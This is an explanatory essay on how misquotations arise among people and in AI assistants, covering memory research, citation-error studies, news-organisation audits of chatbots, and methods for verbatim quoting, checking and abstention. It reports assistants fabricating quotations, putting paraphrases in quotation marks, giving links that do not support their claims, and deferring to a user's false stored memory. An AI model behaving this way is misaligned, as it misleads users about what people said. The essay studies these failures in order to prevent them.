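Garson O'Toole is the pen name of Gregory Sullivan, a former computer science researcher who runs the website Quote Investigator. In his 2017 book *Hemingway Didn't Say That*, he proposes ten mechanisms behind misquotations. The table below relies mainly on the descriptions of these mechanisms in *That Wasn't Twain*, the Qatar Tribune's reprint of a *New York Times* article.

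| Mechanism | What happens |
|---|---|
| Synthesis and streamlining | People simplify a remark as they repeat it |
| Ventriloquy | Someone sums up a person's ideas, and readers later take the summary for that person's own words |
| Proverbial wisdom | A remark with no known source becomes a proverb |
| Textual proximity | Someone whose name or picture appears near the words gets the credit |
| Real-world proximity | Someone with a connection to the true author gets the credit |
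| Similar names | Someone whose name resembles the true author's gets the credit |
| Concoction | Someone makes the quotation up, deliberately or not |
| Historical fiction | A real person gets the credit for lines that a film or novel gave them |
| Capture | A famous person repeats someone else's line and gets the credit |
| Host | A famous person gets the credit for a line they never used |

By these definitions, Twain captured the statistics line, because he really did repeat it, while Disraeli was probably only a host.

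O'Toole's investigation of a line credited to Anton Chekhov shows several mechanisms of misquotation. In the 1954 film *The Country Girl*, Bing Crosby's character says, "Just about anybody can face a crisis. It's that everyday living that's rough." A 1971 textbook on the theatre sharpened this to "Any idiot can face a crisis" and added that day-to-day living "wears you out". The textbook named Clifford Odets as the screenwriter and said the line summed up the lesson of Odets's master, Chekhov. By 1981 someone had credited the line to Chekhov.

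That person may have seen Chekhov's name beside the words (textual proximity) or thought the line sounded like him (ventriloquy). O'Toole cannot tell which. Odets may not have written the line either. He wrote the play the film was based on, but O'Toole could not find the line in a 1951 edition of the play's script and now credits George Seaton, who wrote the screenplay. O'Toole published his first account in 2013 and learned of the film only when a reader wrote to him more than two years later, so even a careful search can miss the source for a long time.

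The list explains past misquotations but does not measure how common each mechanism is. In *Request for Modern Examples of Misquotation*, a message to other word researchers, O'Toole (2015) called the mechanisms "conjectural". He also described a newer mechanism, in which people sometimes credit a Twitter message to a well-known person who reposted it.

According to TeleRead (2017), O'Toole believes that most of the misquotations covered in his book were accidents, though he admits that deliberate forgery is hard to prove. WGBH's *Lincoln Said What?* (2017) also describes most misattributions as accidental, but adds that people have used false quotations to claim Abraham Lincoln's support for causes from labour rights to the fight against Prohibition.

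Some alterations are deliberate but well meant. When an American vice president compared his office to a pitcher of warm piss, newspapers changed "piss" to "spit", according to *The Wilson Quarterly*.

### Remembering the meaning and guessing the speaker

People forget exact wording quickly. In a 1967 experiment, 96 people listened to 24 recorded passages. After each one, they heard a test sentence and said whether it was identical to a sentence in the passage or slightly different. Some changes affected the meaning and others only the form, such as a switch from active to passive voice. Listeners noticed both kinds of change when tested immediately. After hearing another 80 to 160 syllables of the passage (roughly 50 to 100 words), they still noticed changes in meaning but did little better than chance on changes in form.

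This test was also easier than quoting a remark from memory an hour later, because the listeners only had to recognise a sentence, not produce every word. Unless a remark was very short or striking, a faithful paraphrase is about the best anyone can expect.

Remembering who said something is a separate problem. Psychologists call the way people work out where a memory came from "source monitoring", following a 1993 paper by Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay. *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring* describes the usual laboratory test. People first learn statements from different sources. Some statements suit their source and others do not, as when a doctor says something people would expect from a lawyer. They then see old and new statements and say whether each is old and, if so, where it came from.

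In two such experiments, Bayen and colleagues (2000) found that people named the source of a statement more accurately when the statement suited that source. As *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* explains, expectations seem to affect people's guesses and not their ability to remember the source.

A simplified version of the model that researchers use to separate memory from guessing shows how this works. Let d be the chance that someone remembers which of two people made a statement, and g the chance that, without a memory, they guess the person it suits. For statements they recognise as old,

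accuracy when the statement suits its speaker = d + (1 − d) × g

accuracy when it suits the other person = d + (1 − d) × (1 − g)

Suppose that people remember half of the speakers and, for the rest, guess the more suitable person 80% of the time. They will correctly attribute 90% of the expected statements and 60% of the unexpected ones, although they remember the speakers equally well in both cases. If they remember none of the speakers, the figures fall to 80% and 20%.

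People can also guess who said something from experience. If most statements of a certain kind came from one source, people tend to credit that source with others of that kind in about the same proportion. Someone who has heard 100 witty political retorts, 60 of them attributed to Churchill, may therefore guess Churchill for the next one.

These guesses matter most when memory is poor. In *Stereotypes as Source-Monitoring Cues*, people were more likely to credit someone with behaviour that fitted a stereotype than with behaviour that contradicted it, but only when the real source was hard to work out and the experiment had impaired their recollection.

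The history of the statistics joke includes two likely errors of this kind. In 1891 a correspondent of the magazine *Notes and Queries* recalled the version about expert witnesses but had forgotten which judge it was credited to, suggesting it was credited "probably to any one whom it fitted". Thirty years later, an accountant wrote that he had never forgotten reading the statistics version in James Payn's column in the *Illustrated London News*. A search of the paper's electronic archive didn't find it, though searches of old newspapers can miss things. He may have remembered the joke correctly but attached it to a witty columnist he used to read.

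### How often scholars misreport their sources

Scholars work from written sources and cite them in every paper, yet they still misreport many of them. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 references in medical publications against the works they cited. "Quotation" here means any claim that an author credits to a source, usually without quotation marks. The brief in *Leiske v. Kidd* contained an inaccurate quotation in this sense after the lawyer removed the quotation marks.

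An estimated 16.9% of the claims were wrong, and 8.0% had major errors, which usually means that the source did not support the claim. One early study found a paper that said memory was intact in a certain brain disorder and cited a source that never mentioned the disorder. The minor errors included a reference to 42 patients where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also includes claims that cite a paper that was itself citing someone else. Many researchers count these as errors because readers will not find the original evidence there.

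The error rate has not improved since the 1980s, and more prestigious journals did only slightly better. It varied so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. About half the studies reported the number of references they had checked but not the number of claims, so Baethge and Jergas had to estimate it. This probably makes their overall figure too low, because studies with complete data had an average error rate of 21.5%.

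These rates are not comparable with a chatbot's rate of false quotations. A scholar who misreports a finding has usually chosen a real paper and often misread it or relied on someone else's summary. A quotation also has to match the source's exact words, which is a stricter test than reporting a finding accurately. But the figures do show that experts sometimes misreport sources available to them, and that peer review does not always catch the error.

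### Where models make similar errors

Human misquotation most closely resembles the frequency effects in the recall tests when people wrongly credit a remark to someone famous. If a person and a model guess Churchill, they may both be relying on how often his name appears with that kind of remark.

People and models may still differ in whether they retain the right answer when they misquote. People in source-monitoring experiments seem to guess when they cannot remember the speaker. In the overshadowing experiments, the right answer was often still in the model. A better way of asking could therefore help a model more than it would help a person who has forgotten.

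Researchers could turn Keyes's golf example into a simple test by asking a model, in English and in German, who called golf a good walk spoiled. If the answer was Twain in English and Tucholsky in German, then it would depend more on how often each name appears with those words in each language than on how famous the two writers are overall. The recall tests could not separate these two influences.

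Misattribution through textual proximity resembles a binding error. The reader who credited Chekhov probably had his name and the line on the same page, just as a model with a transcript has the wrong speaker's name close to the right words. Proximity in training data could also cause errors. A model trained on the 1971 textbook would learn to predict Chekhov's name shortly after the line. If its training data contained few other examples, it might not learn that the passage credits the line to Odets.

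Ventriloquy is very similar to what happened in several newsrooms, where a summary of a person's views ended up in quotation marks. When people make this mistake, the summary and the quotation marks usually come at different times. A critic openly sums up an author's idea, and a later reader mistakes the summary for a quotation. According to the *New York Times*'s account of the Poilievre error, a single tool wrote the summary and presented it as a quotation, so no version was ever labelled as a summary.

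The comparison is weaker for streamlining. People change a line in ways that make it easier to repeat, as the textbook did with "any idiot", whereas models that reproduced memorised books imperfectly made mostly trivial changes. Over many retellings, the dull versions are forgotten. A model can write a crisp line at the first attempt, perhaps because its training text is full of lines that have survived such retelling.

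The comparison with human memory holds for what a model learned in training (its parametric memory), but not for text in its context. A model may have learned what a person thinks from many articles without storing any single sentence, much as a listener remembers what a speaker meant but not the exact words. However, a listener forgets the words within a few sentences, whereas a model with a transcript in its context can copy a passage exactly even after thousands of words. If it paraphrases the transcript inside quotation marks, the cause cannot be that the wording has faded as it does for people.

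### Speeches that nobody gave

Drift usually begins with a real remark. Someone did write the joke about experts, and the same is true of Crosby's line. A model can produce a sentence that isn't based on any earlier remark, in one step and in a few seconds. It can also write a different one for the next user, so there may be only one copy of each, which nobody else has had a chance to compare with an earlier version.

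If a quotation has drifted, an investigator should be able to find older versions with different wording or other speakers. For a fabricated quotation, a search should find only the speaker's general views and perhaps some similar phrases. Failing to find older versions proves little by itself, because the source may be something that nobody has thought to check, like the film in the Chekhov case.

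But people also invent speech without any drift. The Greek historian Thucydides included many long speeches in his account of the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC. He explained that he and his informants had found it hard to remember the exact words, so he had each speaker say what he thought the occasion called for, while keeping as close as he could to the general sense of what they had really said. Scholars still argue about how much of the speeches he made up.

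Thucydides' method resembles a language model's in two ways. He had only the gist of many speeches, and he was writing a kind of history in which readers expected leaders to speak at important moments, much as readers of a modern news report expect quotations at certain points. But he told his readers what he was doing, and they did not expect a transcript, whereas newspaper readers expect the words inside quotation marks to be exact.

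*Masson v. New Yorker* was about that promise. If Janet Malcolm wrote any of her disputed notes from memory, the 1967 experiment suggests they would have kept Masson's meaning much better than his wording. She could then have put some of his statements into her own words without meaning to deceive anyone, though the experiment cannot show whether she did.

A person can say how a quotation came about. Malcolm could describe her notes and Thucydides could describe his method, even if others doubted their accounts. A model can also produce an explanation, but it generates it the same way it generated the quotation, so the explanation is not a record of where the words came from.

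### Misquotations that models learn from people

A model may also repeat a false quotation that people have been repeating for a century. If thousands of web pages credit Twain with "lies, damned lies, and statistics", a model that learns its training text well will associate the line with him. It is then wrong because it accurately recalls what people have written.

Language models have plenty of misquotations to learn from. Langworth's list of false Churchill quotations fills four posts, and he found too many on the website A-Z Quotes to get through them all. MPR News reports that the Republican National Committee marked Lincoln's birthday in 2017 with a line about "the life in your years", though there is no evidence that he said or wrote it. Baethge and Jergas raise the same concern about medical papers, warning that AI may simply pass on the errors in the written record.

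A model can make a popular error more common than it was in the training text. Suppose 70% of the pages that quote a certain line credit Churchill and 30% credit the real author. A model that matches these proportions will name Churchill in about 70% of its answers if the software samples in proportion to the probabilities, and in all of them if the software always picks the most likely token.

Researchers were testing for learned misquotations before ChatGPT appeared. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on subjects about which many people hold false beliefs, including a category for misquotations. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of all the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, which the researchers took as a sign that the larger models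 were better at imitating human falsehoods.

Those results are now mainly of historical interest. The models are long out of date, and the questions have been online for years, so newer models may have trained on the answers. Famous misquotations are also an easy test in one respect, because people like O'Toole and Shapiro have published corrections that a model can learn too. A model may have learned that Disraeli probably did not coin the statistics line and still repeat a misattribution that nobody has investigated.

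Human errors can also enter a model through its context. Many assistants store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a stored memory is wrong. They asked three models factual questions, first without a memory and then with one that pointed to a false answer, such as a user's memory of being taught at school that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from space.

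All three models became less accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of its answers that followed the false suggestion rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. In the main test, the smaller Qwen3-8B got 49.1% of such factual questions right without memory and 30.6% when it had the user's full earlier conversations.

The same thing could happen with a quotation. People often credit Albert Einstein with defining insanity as doing the same thing over and over and expecting different results, although nobody has traced the line to him. A user might mention in March that it is a favourite Einstein quotation, then ask the assistant in June who said it. If the assistant retrieves the earlier remark and treats it as evidence, it will repeat the misattribution as confirmed fact, even if the model would have answered correctly without stored memories.

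## Audits and trials of retrieval: when the source is available

A stored memory like the one about Einstein is a poor source, but an assistant can search the web for a better one and copy a person's words from it. In the AttriBench tests, models named almost every speaker correctly once the answer was in the prompt. The assistants people use every day do less well. When journalists checked four of them in the early summer of 2025, about one in eight answers that contained quotations had a serious error in a quotation.

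### From a question to a quotation

When a user asks what Varden, the imaginary mayor, said about the bridge, an assistant with a search tool usually works in four steps:

1. Search: it turns the question into a query and gets back a list of pages.
2. Fetch: it downloads some of those pages or opens stored copies of them.
3. Select: it splits long pages into passages and keeps the ones that best match the question. Often a separate model turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, q and p, and the software ranks the passages by (q · p) / (|q| |p|), which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.
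4. Write: it puts the chosen passages into the model's context, and the model generates an answer token by token.

A false quotation can enter at every step. The examples in the table are made up.

| Step | What goes wrong | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The top result is about last year's bridge debate | Varden's real words from the wrong occasion |
| Fetch | The council's website blocks AI tools, so the model sees only a headline | A quotation written to suit the headline |
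| Select | The chosen passage has "she said", but the name is in the passage before it | Varden's words under another councillor's name |
| Write | The article reports Varden's view indirectly | The model's summary in quotation marks |

The third step ranks passages by how closely they match the subject of the question, so a long discussion of the bridge can rank above the passage in which Varden speaks.

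Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence. Among the methods that draw on outside documents, 58% fetch them before writing, 20% use documents supplied in the prompt and 4% search while they write. The remaining 18% write first and look for support afterwards. Writing first is risky for quotations because the words come from parametric memory, and the search may link them to a page that only covers the same subject.

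Even a model with the right passage in its context may not use it. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, a researcher named Liu who audited four early AI search engines warned that there was no easy way to know how much of an answer came from the search results and how much the model had generated itself.

### Finding the right article

In February 2025 Columbia's Tow Center tested whether AI search tools could trace a passage to its source, as CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes. The researchers copied one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. They gave the excerpts to eight tools and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results.

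The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles it was given, used hedging language only 15 times and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot was the only tool that declined more queries than it answered.

The researchers supplied the quoted text, so the tools could get only the source wrong, and these rates don't measure false quotation. But a tool that cannot find an article from one of its sentences will also struggle to find it when a user gives only a name and a topic.

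Blocked pages explain some of the failures, but not all. Ten of the 20 publishers allowed Google's Gemini to read their sites, yet Gemini gave only one completely correct answer. The *San Francisco Chronicle* let OpenAI's search tool read its site, and its owner had a content deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified just one of the paper's ten excerpts. Conversely, Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from *National Geographic*, even though the site blocks Perplexity. It may have ignored the block or found the text elsewhere, since many news articles also appear on sites such as Yahoo News.

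Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited web addresses that led to error pages, including some answers that named the right article. An invented address removes the easiest way for a reader to check a quotation, even if the quotation is accurate. The researchers ran each query only once, and a second run would probably have given somewhat different results.

### Checking the words

The BBC's *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025) covers quotations directly. In December 2024, BBC staff put 100 news questions to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and told them to use BBC News sources where possible. The BBC lifted its usual blocks on these assistants for the test. Its journalists, 45 in all, reviewed 362 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They found at least one significant problem in 51% of the answers.

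According to the report's summary, 13% of the quotations from BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article cited. That figure is eight faulty quotations divided by the 62 answers that contained BBC quotations. Since one answer can contain several quotations, the share of quotations that were faulty is at most 13% and probably lower. None of the eight came from ChatGPT, but eight cases are too few to rank the assistants.

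The count can include genuine quotations with the wrong link. In an answer about the death of the broadcaster Michael Mosley, Perplexity quoted a police source whose words were in a different BBC article from the one it cited. Someone checking only the cited page would think the quotation was invented.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a later, much larger test. The EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and 21 other organisations in 18 countries. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real audiences, and one was why Justin Trudeau had resigned. The broadcasters again removed their blocks and asked the assistants to use their reporting. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers, of which 1,053 contained direct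 quotations.

The quotation percentages below are calculated from the report's counts and cover only answers with quotations. The last column covers all answers.

| Assistant | Answers with quotations | Significant quotation problem | Lesser quotation problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 262 | 11% | 25% | 24% |
| Copilot (model not disclosed) | 190 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
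| Gemini (2.5 Flash) | 290 | 20% | 36% | 72% |
| Perplexity (model not disclosed) | 311 | 11% | 26% | 15% |
| All four | 1,053 | 12% | 28% | 31% |

The last column covers claims that the cited page does not support, missing links and false statements about where information came from, rather than misquotation. Copilot and Perplexity had the same rate of these sourcing problems, but Perplexity was more than twice as likely to misquote. Gemini's 72% partly reflects how it words its answers. It made unverifiable claims such as "according to Radio France" in 54% of them, while no other assistant did so in more than 4%. The EBU and BBC suggest this may have been a response to the instruction to use a particular broadcaster.

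Copilot may have had the fewest misquotations partly because it quoted people sparingly. It quoted someone in 28% of its answers, compared with 46% for Perplexity. Counting answers with no quotations, 1% of Copilot's answers and 9% of Gemini's had significant quotation problems.

All four kinds of error from the first section appeared. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity gave quotations from the Unite union and the city council that the journalists could not find anywhere. In the same answer, under the heading "Key Quotes", it put quotation marks around a paraphrase of a remark by Unite's general secretary, Sharon Graham. It kept the figure of £8,000 but changed "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions".

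Another of Perplexity's changes altered the meaning of a European Parliament statement that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity wrote that they "remain unmet". ChatGPT made a binding error when it credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair". The article it cited correctly attributed those words to Yulia Svyrydenko, a minister in his government.

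Unblocking websites did not prevent such errors. In 87 of the 128 answers with a significant quotation problem, the journalists reported that at least one faulty quotation was attributed to their own organisation's reporting. The broadcasters had unblocked those pages, so many of the errors probably arose in the selecting or writing steps. However, a link does not prove that the model had the page's text in its context. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called some of the links they checked "ceremonial citations" because the links gave an impression of research without supporting the claim.

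The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. They reduced the risk of bias by hiding the assistants' names and having a second team recheck every significant problem. The questions were not designed to cause errors, and many were simple, such as who the pope is. But asking an assistant to rely on one broadcaster is unusual and may have led to more errors than an ordinary question would.

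It is unclear whether quoting improved between the two tests, because the quotation figures, 13% and 12%, aren't comparable. The first counts faulty BBC quotations, however small the change, while the second counts answers with at least one serious error in a quotation from any source. Among answers to the BBC's own questions, the share with a significant problem of any kind did fall, from 51% to 37%, even though the BBC used paid versions of three assistants in the first test and free ones in the second.

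The models in both tests are now out of date, but the figures are still in use. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) cites the October 2025 results. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has since begun a new series of tests. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put 22 questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks and found many accurate answers, along with outdated facts and some inconsistency from day to day. They scored facts, sources and balance, but did not score quotations separately. Repeating each question would help in testing quotations too, because an assistant that copies a remark correctly one day may paraphrase it the next.

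### Copying instead of writing

A model that generates a quotation token by token can get it wrong even with the source in its context. Developers can avoid this by having software copy the words directly from the source.

One way to prevent misquotation is to number the sentences of a transcript before the model reads them. If Varden's sentence about the bridge is number 12, the model writes "Varden told the council:" followed by a marker for sentence 12. A program then replaces the marker with the sentence from the transcript. The model chooses what to quote but doesn't write the quoted words, so it cannot change them. If the program also takes the speaker's name from the transcript, the model cannot attribute the sentence to another speaker, such as Reck.

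Some commercial tools work similarly. Anthropic's citations feature for developers splits supplied documents into sentences. When the model cites a passage, the software copies the text from the document and returns it with its position. The model still generates the sentences around the citation in the ordinary way, so the feature does not guarantee that any words they place in quotation marks are exact.

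Another method leaves the writing to the model but limits its choices. After an opening quotation mark, the software sets the probability of every token to zero unless it continues some passage in the source:

P′(w | c) = P(w | c) / Z if w continues a passage in the source, and 0 otherwise

where c is the text so far and Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. In the transcript, "We will repair the" can then lead only to "bridge". If the model would have preferred "roads", it no longer has that option.

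An early system of this kind was GopherCite, which Jacob Menick and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2022. It supported each answer with a quotation from a web page, and its sampling was restricted so that the quotation was verbatim. People judged its answers plausible and supported for 80% of one set of factual questions and 67% of a set that needed longer explanations. The remaining failures show that a word-for-word quotation can still fail to support the claim next to it.

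Little of the research since then has focused on verbatim quotation. Of the papers that Schreieder and colleagues surveyed, 75% are about citing evidence and only 13% about quoting it. Most systems point to a whole document or a paragraph, while 12% of the papers deal with single sentences and 2% with single tokens. A reader given a link to a 40-page report still has to find the remark in it.

*QUILL* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared stored quotations with generated ones. The researchers collected 600 passages in Chinese and English, each with a gap where a famous quotation belonged, and asked models to fill the gap from memory. GPT-4o wrote a real quotation 79% of the time, but the quotation matched the author or work named in the passage only 23% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70% and 39%. When a model instead inserted a line from a collection of 32,022 quotations, both scores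 were 100%.

The perfect scores follow largely from the design, since Xiao and colleagues explain that the quotations are authentic because they come from the collection. But in the last step a model inserts the chosen line and can reword it to fit the passage, so only a check of the finished text would show whether the wording was unchanged. Choosing a suitable line was also much harder than finding a real one. The team's ranking method put the reference quotation first 49% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4o.

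### Checking the finished text

After a model writes its answer, a program can check each quotation by extracting the text between the quotation marks and searching for an exact match in the source. Before searching, it should make curly and straight quotation marks the same, remove line breaks and rejoin words hyphenated across lines. Where an ellipsis marks omitted words, the program should search for each part separately and check that the parts appear in the right order.

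This check takes a fraction of a second and, unlike detectors such as RAGLens, needs no access to the model's internal activity. Rosenbaum could have run it on the quotations that ChatGPT gave him from a transcript. It would also have caught the quotations that Copilot fabricated in the health research trial.

Such a check is most useful for long documents, since few people will reread the transcript of a three-hour hearing to confirm one sentence. Long documents are also harder for the model, as the binding experiments with added filler showed. Length doesn't affect a search program, which can also report the page where it found the words.

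The check has to be strict. Many programs measure similarity instead, often with

similarity = 1 − (number of character edits) / (length of the longer text)

where an edit adds, removes or replaces one character. A developer might count anything above 0.8 as a match to allow for stray commas and spelling. But "I will not resign" and "I will now resign" differ by one character out of 17, so their similarity is 1 − 1/17, or 0.94. At a threshold of 0.8, a quotation of 100 characters could contain 20 edits and still pass.

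A real error from the BBC's test would also get through. After the singer Liam Payne died, his family issued a statement, and Perplexity misquoted it by moving "forever", adding "always", and replacing "funny" with "loving". Restoring the original wording takes 24 character edits in a text of 125 characters, which gives a similarity of 0.81. The family did not describe him in the altered words, though most readers would probably say the meaning was close.

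The same problem can affect training. Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026), in *Models for minimalist RAG*, trained a small model to answer questions from retrieved passages and rewarded it with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between. The two sentences about resigning share three of their four words, so the wrong one would score 0.75. Rough agreement is often good enough for answering questions, but a model meant to quote exactly would need a reward that drops to zero when a word changes. The model learned to cite its passages in 42.4% of responses, up from 36.9% in the training examples, although the reward didn't require citations.

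When an exact search fails, similarity scores can still be used to find the closest sentence in the source. An editor can then compare the two versions with the differences marked. For Graham's remark, the editor would see that "savage" had become "drastic".

An exact search will also reject some acceptable quotations. It cannot match a translation to the original, which matters for a test in 14 languages or for any newspaper that prints foreign news. Automatic transcripts contain mistakes, so a quotation that is correct in the recording may fail against the transcript. Editors who allow small grammatical corrections would have to approve them by hand. These false alarms take some time to check, but each one gives a person a reason to look at the source.

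### What an exact match cannot confirm

A model can quote real words but credit them to the wrong speaker. The BBC found that Perplexity had credited the UK's Covid-19 inquiry with calling Wales's early response to the pandemic "passive, slow and disjointed". The words came from a lawyer for bereaved families, and an inquiry's findings carry a different weight from one side's argument. A program that only looked for the phrase would have missed the error. Checking the speaker is simple when a transcript labels every turn. In a news article, the program may have to work out who "she" is, the same task that proved harder for models in novels.

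Even with speaker labels, matching a very short quotation to the source gives little protection against misattribution. The words "balanced and fair" could appear several times in a long hearing, from people on opposite sides. The program should record where it found the match so an editor can see which occurrence the model quoted.

An exact quotation can also mislead if the writer leaves out the surrounding words or the setting. If Varden told the council, "We will close the bridge for good if you reject this budget," any search would find the first seven words, but quoting only those would make a threat look like a decision. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini answered with lines from a comedy segment without mentioning that it was comedy. Gemini had also changed the wording, but correcting it would not have told the reader that the speaker was joking.

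Finally, the source itself may be wrong. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Justin Trudeau had spoken of a "stupid trade war". According to the journalist who checked the answer, Trudeau had called the tariffs "a very stupid thing to do", but several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. The journalist thought ChatGPT had probably picked up the error from their reports.

Collections of quotations have the same weakness. Xiao and colleagues took their English quotations from BrainyQuote, Goodreads and A-Z Quotes, the site where Langworth found so many false Churchill lines. They had people check 100 quotations from each of the collection's three parts, and 97 to 99 of each 100 passed. But the checkers looked for references with a search engine, and a misquotation repeated on thousands of websites can easily pass such a test.

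The false Poilievre quotation shows how this could happen with a respected newspaper. The New York Times took more than two weeks to correct it. During that time, an assistant could have found the article, copied the remark exactly and named the same speaker as the Times. Comparing its answer with the article would have revealed no error. Someone had to check Poilievre's speeches to discover that the quotation was false, as the reader who questioned it did.

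## Trials of abstention: when the model can decline to quote

An assistant that searches for a remark and finds nothing can still write one from what it learned in training. It should decline to quote, but it doesn't always have to refuse to answer, because it may have learned roughly what someone said without learning the exact words.

Suppose a user asks what Varden, the imaginary mayor, told her council about the bridge. The table lists some possible answers, starting with the one that claims the most.

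| Answer | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Varden told the council, "We will repair the bridge before we build another road." | The speaker, the occasion, the meaning and every word |
| Varden told the council that the bridge repair would come before any new road. | The speaker, the occasion and the meaning |
| Varden has argued for repairing old infrastructure before building more. | Her general position |
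| I don't know what Varden said. The council's minutes may have it. | Only that the model doesn't know |

A model could also give a quotation and warn that the exact words need checking. This is risky because a user can copy the quotation and leave out the warning. The doubt in the 1895 letter about Disraeli may have been lost this way. The warning works better next to a paraphrase, where there are no quotation marks to copy. But a paraphrase can be false too, as the corrected brief in *Leiske v. Kidd* showed.

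### Asking, training and blocking

The simplest way to make a model decline is to tell it to do so when it lacks evidence. Developers can also train it to decline. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model on examples built around the apparent limits of its knowledge, so that it learns to express uncertainty. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with separate rewards for right answers, refusals and errors. A third option is to leave the model unchanged and add a component that blocks weakly supported answers.

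Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to decline with a blocking component, or gate. The gate has the model answer a question three times and then answer a reworded version. It calculates

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

where A is the share of the three answers that agree, P is the overlap between answers to the original and reworded questions, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. If S is above 0.55, the gate blocks the answer.

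Hintsanen tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions, only ten of which had a clear answer in the supplied text. Without the gate or the instruction, the models gave unsupported answers to 30–50% of the questions. The gate alone reduced this to 18–24%. The instruction alone reduced it to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and to 6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Using both kept the two GPT-4o models at zero and reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 4%.

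Hintsanen concludes that both mechanisms are necessary, but the gate added nothing for the two GPT-4o models in this test. It helped GPT-3.5 much more in a second test, with 100 questions and no supplied text. The instruction alone made that model decline 62% of the time, and the gate raised this to 100%.

With the GPT-4o models, the combined system also refused one of the ten answerable questions. With so few questions, the true rate could be much lower or higher. The system needs about 22 model calls per question, which would be expensive in an ordinary chatbot.

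The gate was weakest when two supplied sources disagreed. It let the GPT-4o models answer seven of the ten such questions because they consistently followed one source. The gate could also let a misquotation through if two newspapers printed different versions of a remark, or if a model consistently repeated an error learned in training.

The problem with the second test is that it counts every answer as an error, even a true one, because no supplied text supports it. A system with a perfect score would refuse to quote a famous speech that the model had memorised word for word.

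### Training the model or checking its answers

Terven and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a separate checker, testing Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on short factual questions. Each prompt stated a confidence threshold τ. A right answer earned 1 − τ points, a wrong one lost τ, and "IDK" earned nothing. This scoring is a rescaled version of the penalty formula from the statistical argument.

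The researchers trained four versions of the model with slightly different rewards. They also trained a selector, an adjusted copy of the model that reads a question and a proposed answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. The system shows the answer only if that probability is above a threshold, τ. They compared the selector with the original model's own estimate, corrected using 500 questions.

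The table gives results on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

| Method | Questions answered | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, four versions | 27.5–46.3% | 22.1–31.0% |
| The model's own corrected estimate | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% |

The selector answered more questions than the model's own estimate allowed and made fewer errors. Its training took under two hours, compared with nearly 24 for the reinforcement learning runs. It did much worse on NQ-Open, a second set of questions that it had not trained on. It answered only 9.5% of them and got 43% of those wrong, so refusing every question would have scored higher.

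Reinforcement learning made the model decline far more often than the instruction did, but none of the changes to the reward brought a consistent improvement. One difficulty is that the method compares eight sampled responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the others. If all eight attempt an answer, a higher τ lowers every score equally and has no effect, so the penalty can teach the model about declining only when some samples decline. A model that always produces a quotation when asked for one would learn little about when to decline from this kind of training.

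In earlier experiments, Terven and colleagues tested a claim that Kalai and colleagues had made without testing, that grading without a penalty for errors encourages guessing. They trained each of three models under two rules, one that penalised errors and one that gave a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, and compared the results on two sets of questions. In all six comparisons, the model trained with the penalty scored higher. The score also penalised errors, which favoured that model. Still, the result supports the idea that a model's readiness to guess depends on how developers reward it.

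The error rates in the table are probably too high, because the automatic grader accepted only listed answers. One of the researchers reviewed 150 responses with ChatGPT's help and found that 40 the grader had marked wrong were right in meaning. Such strict grading would suit quotations, since the words have to match.

### Scores that separate errors from refusals

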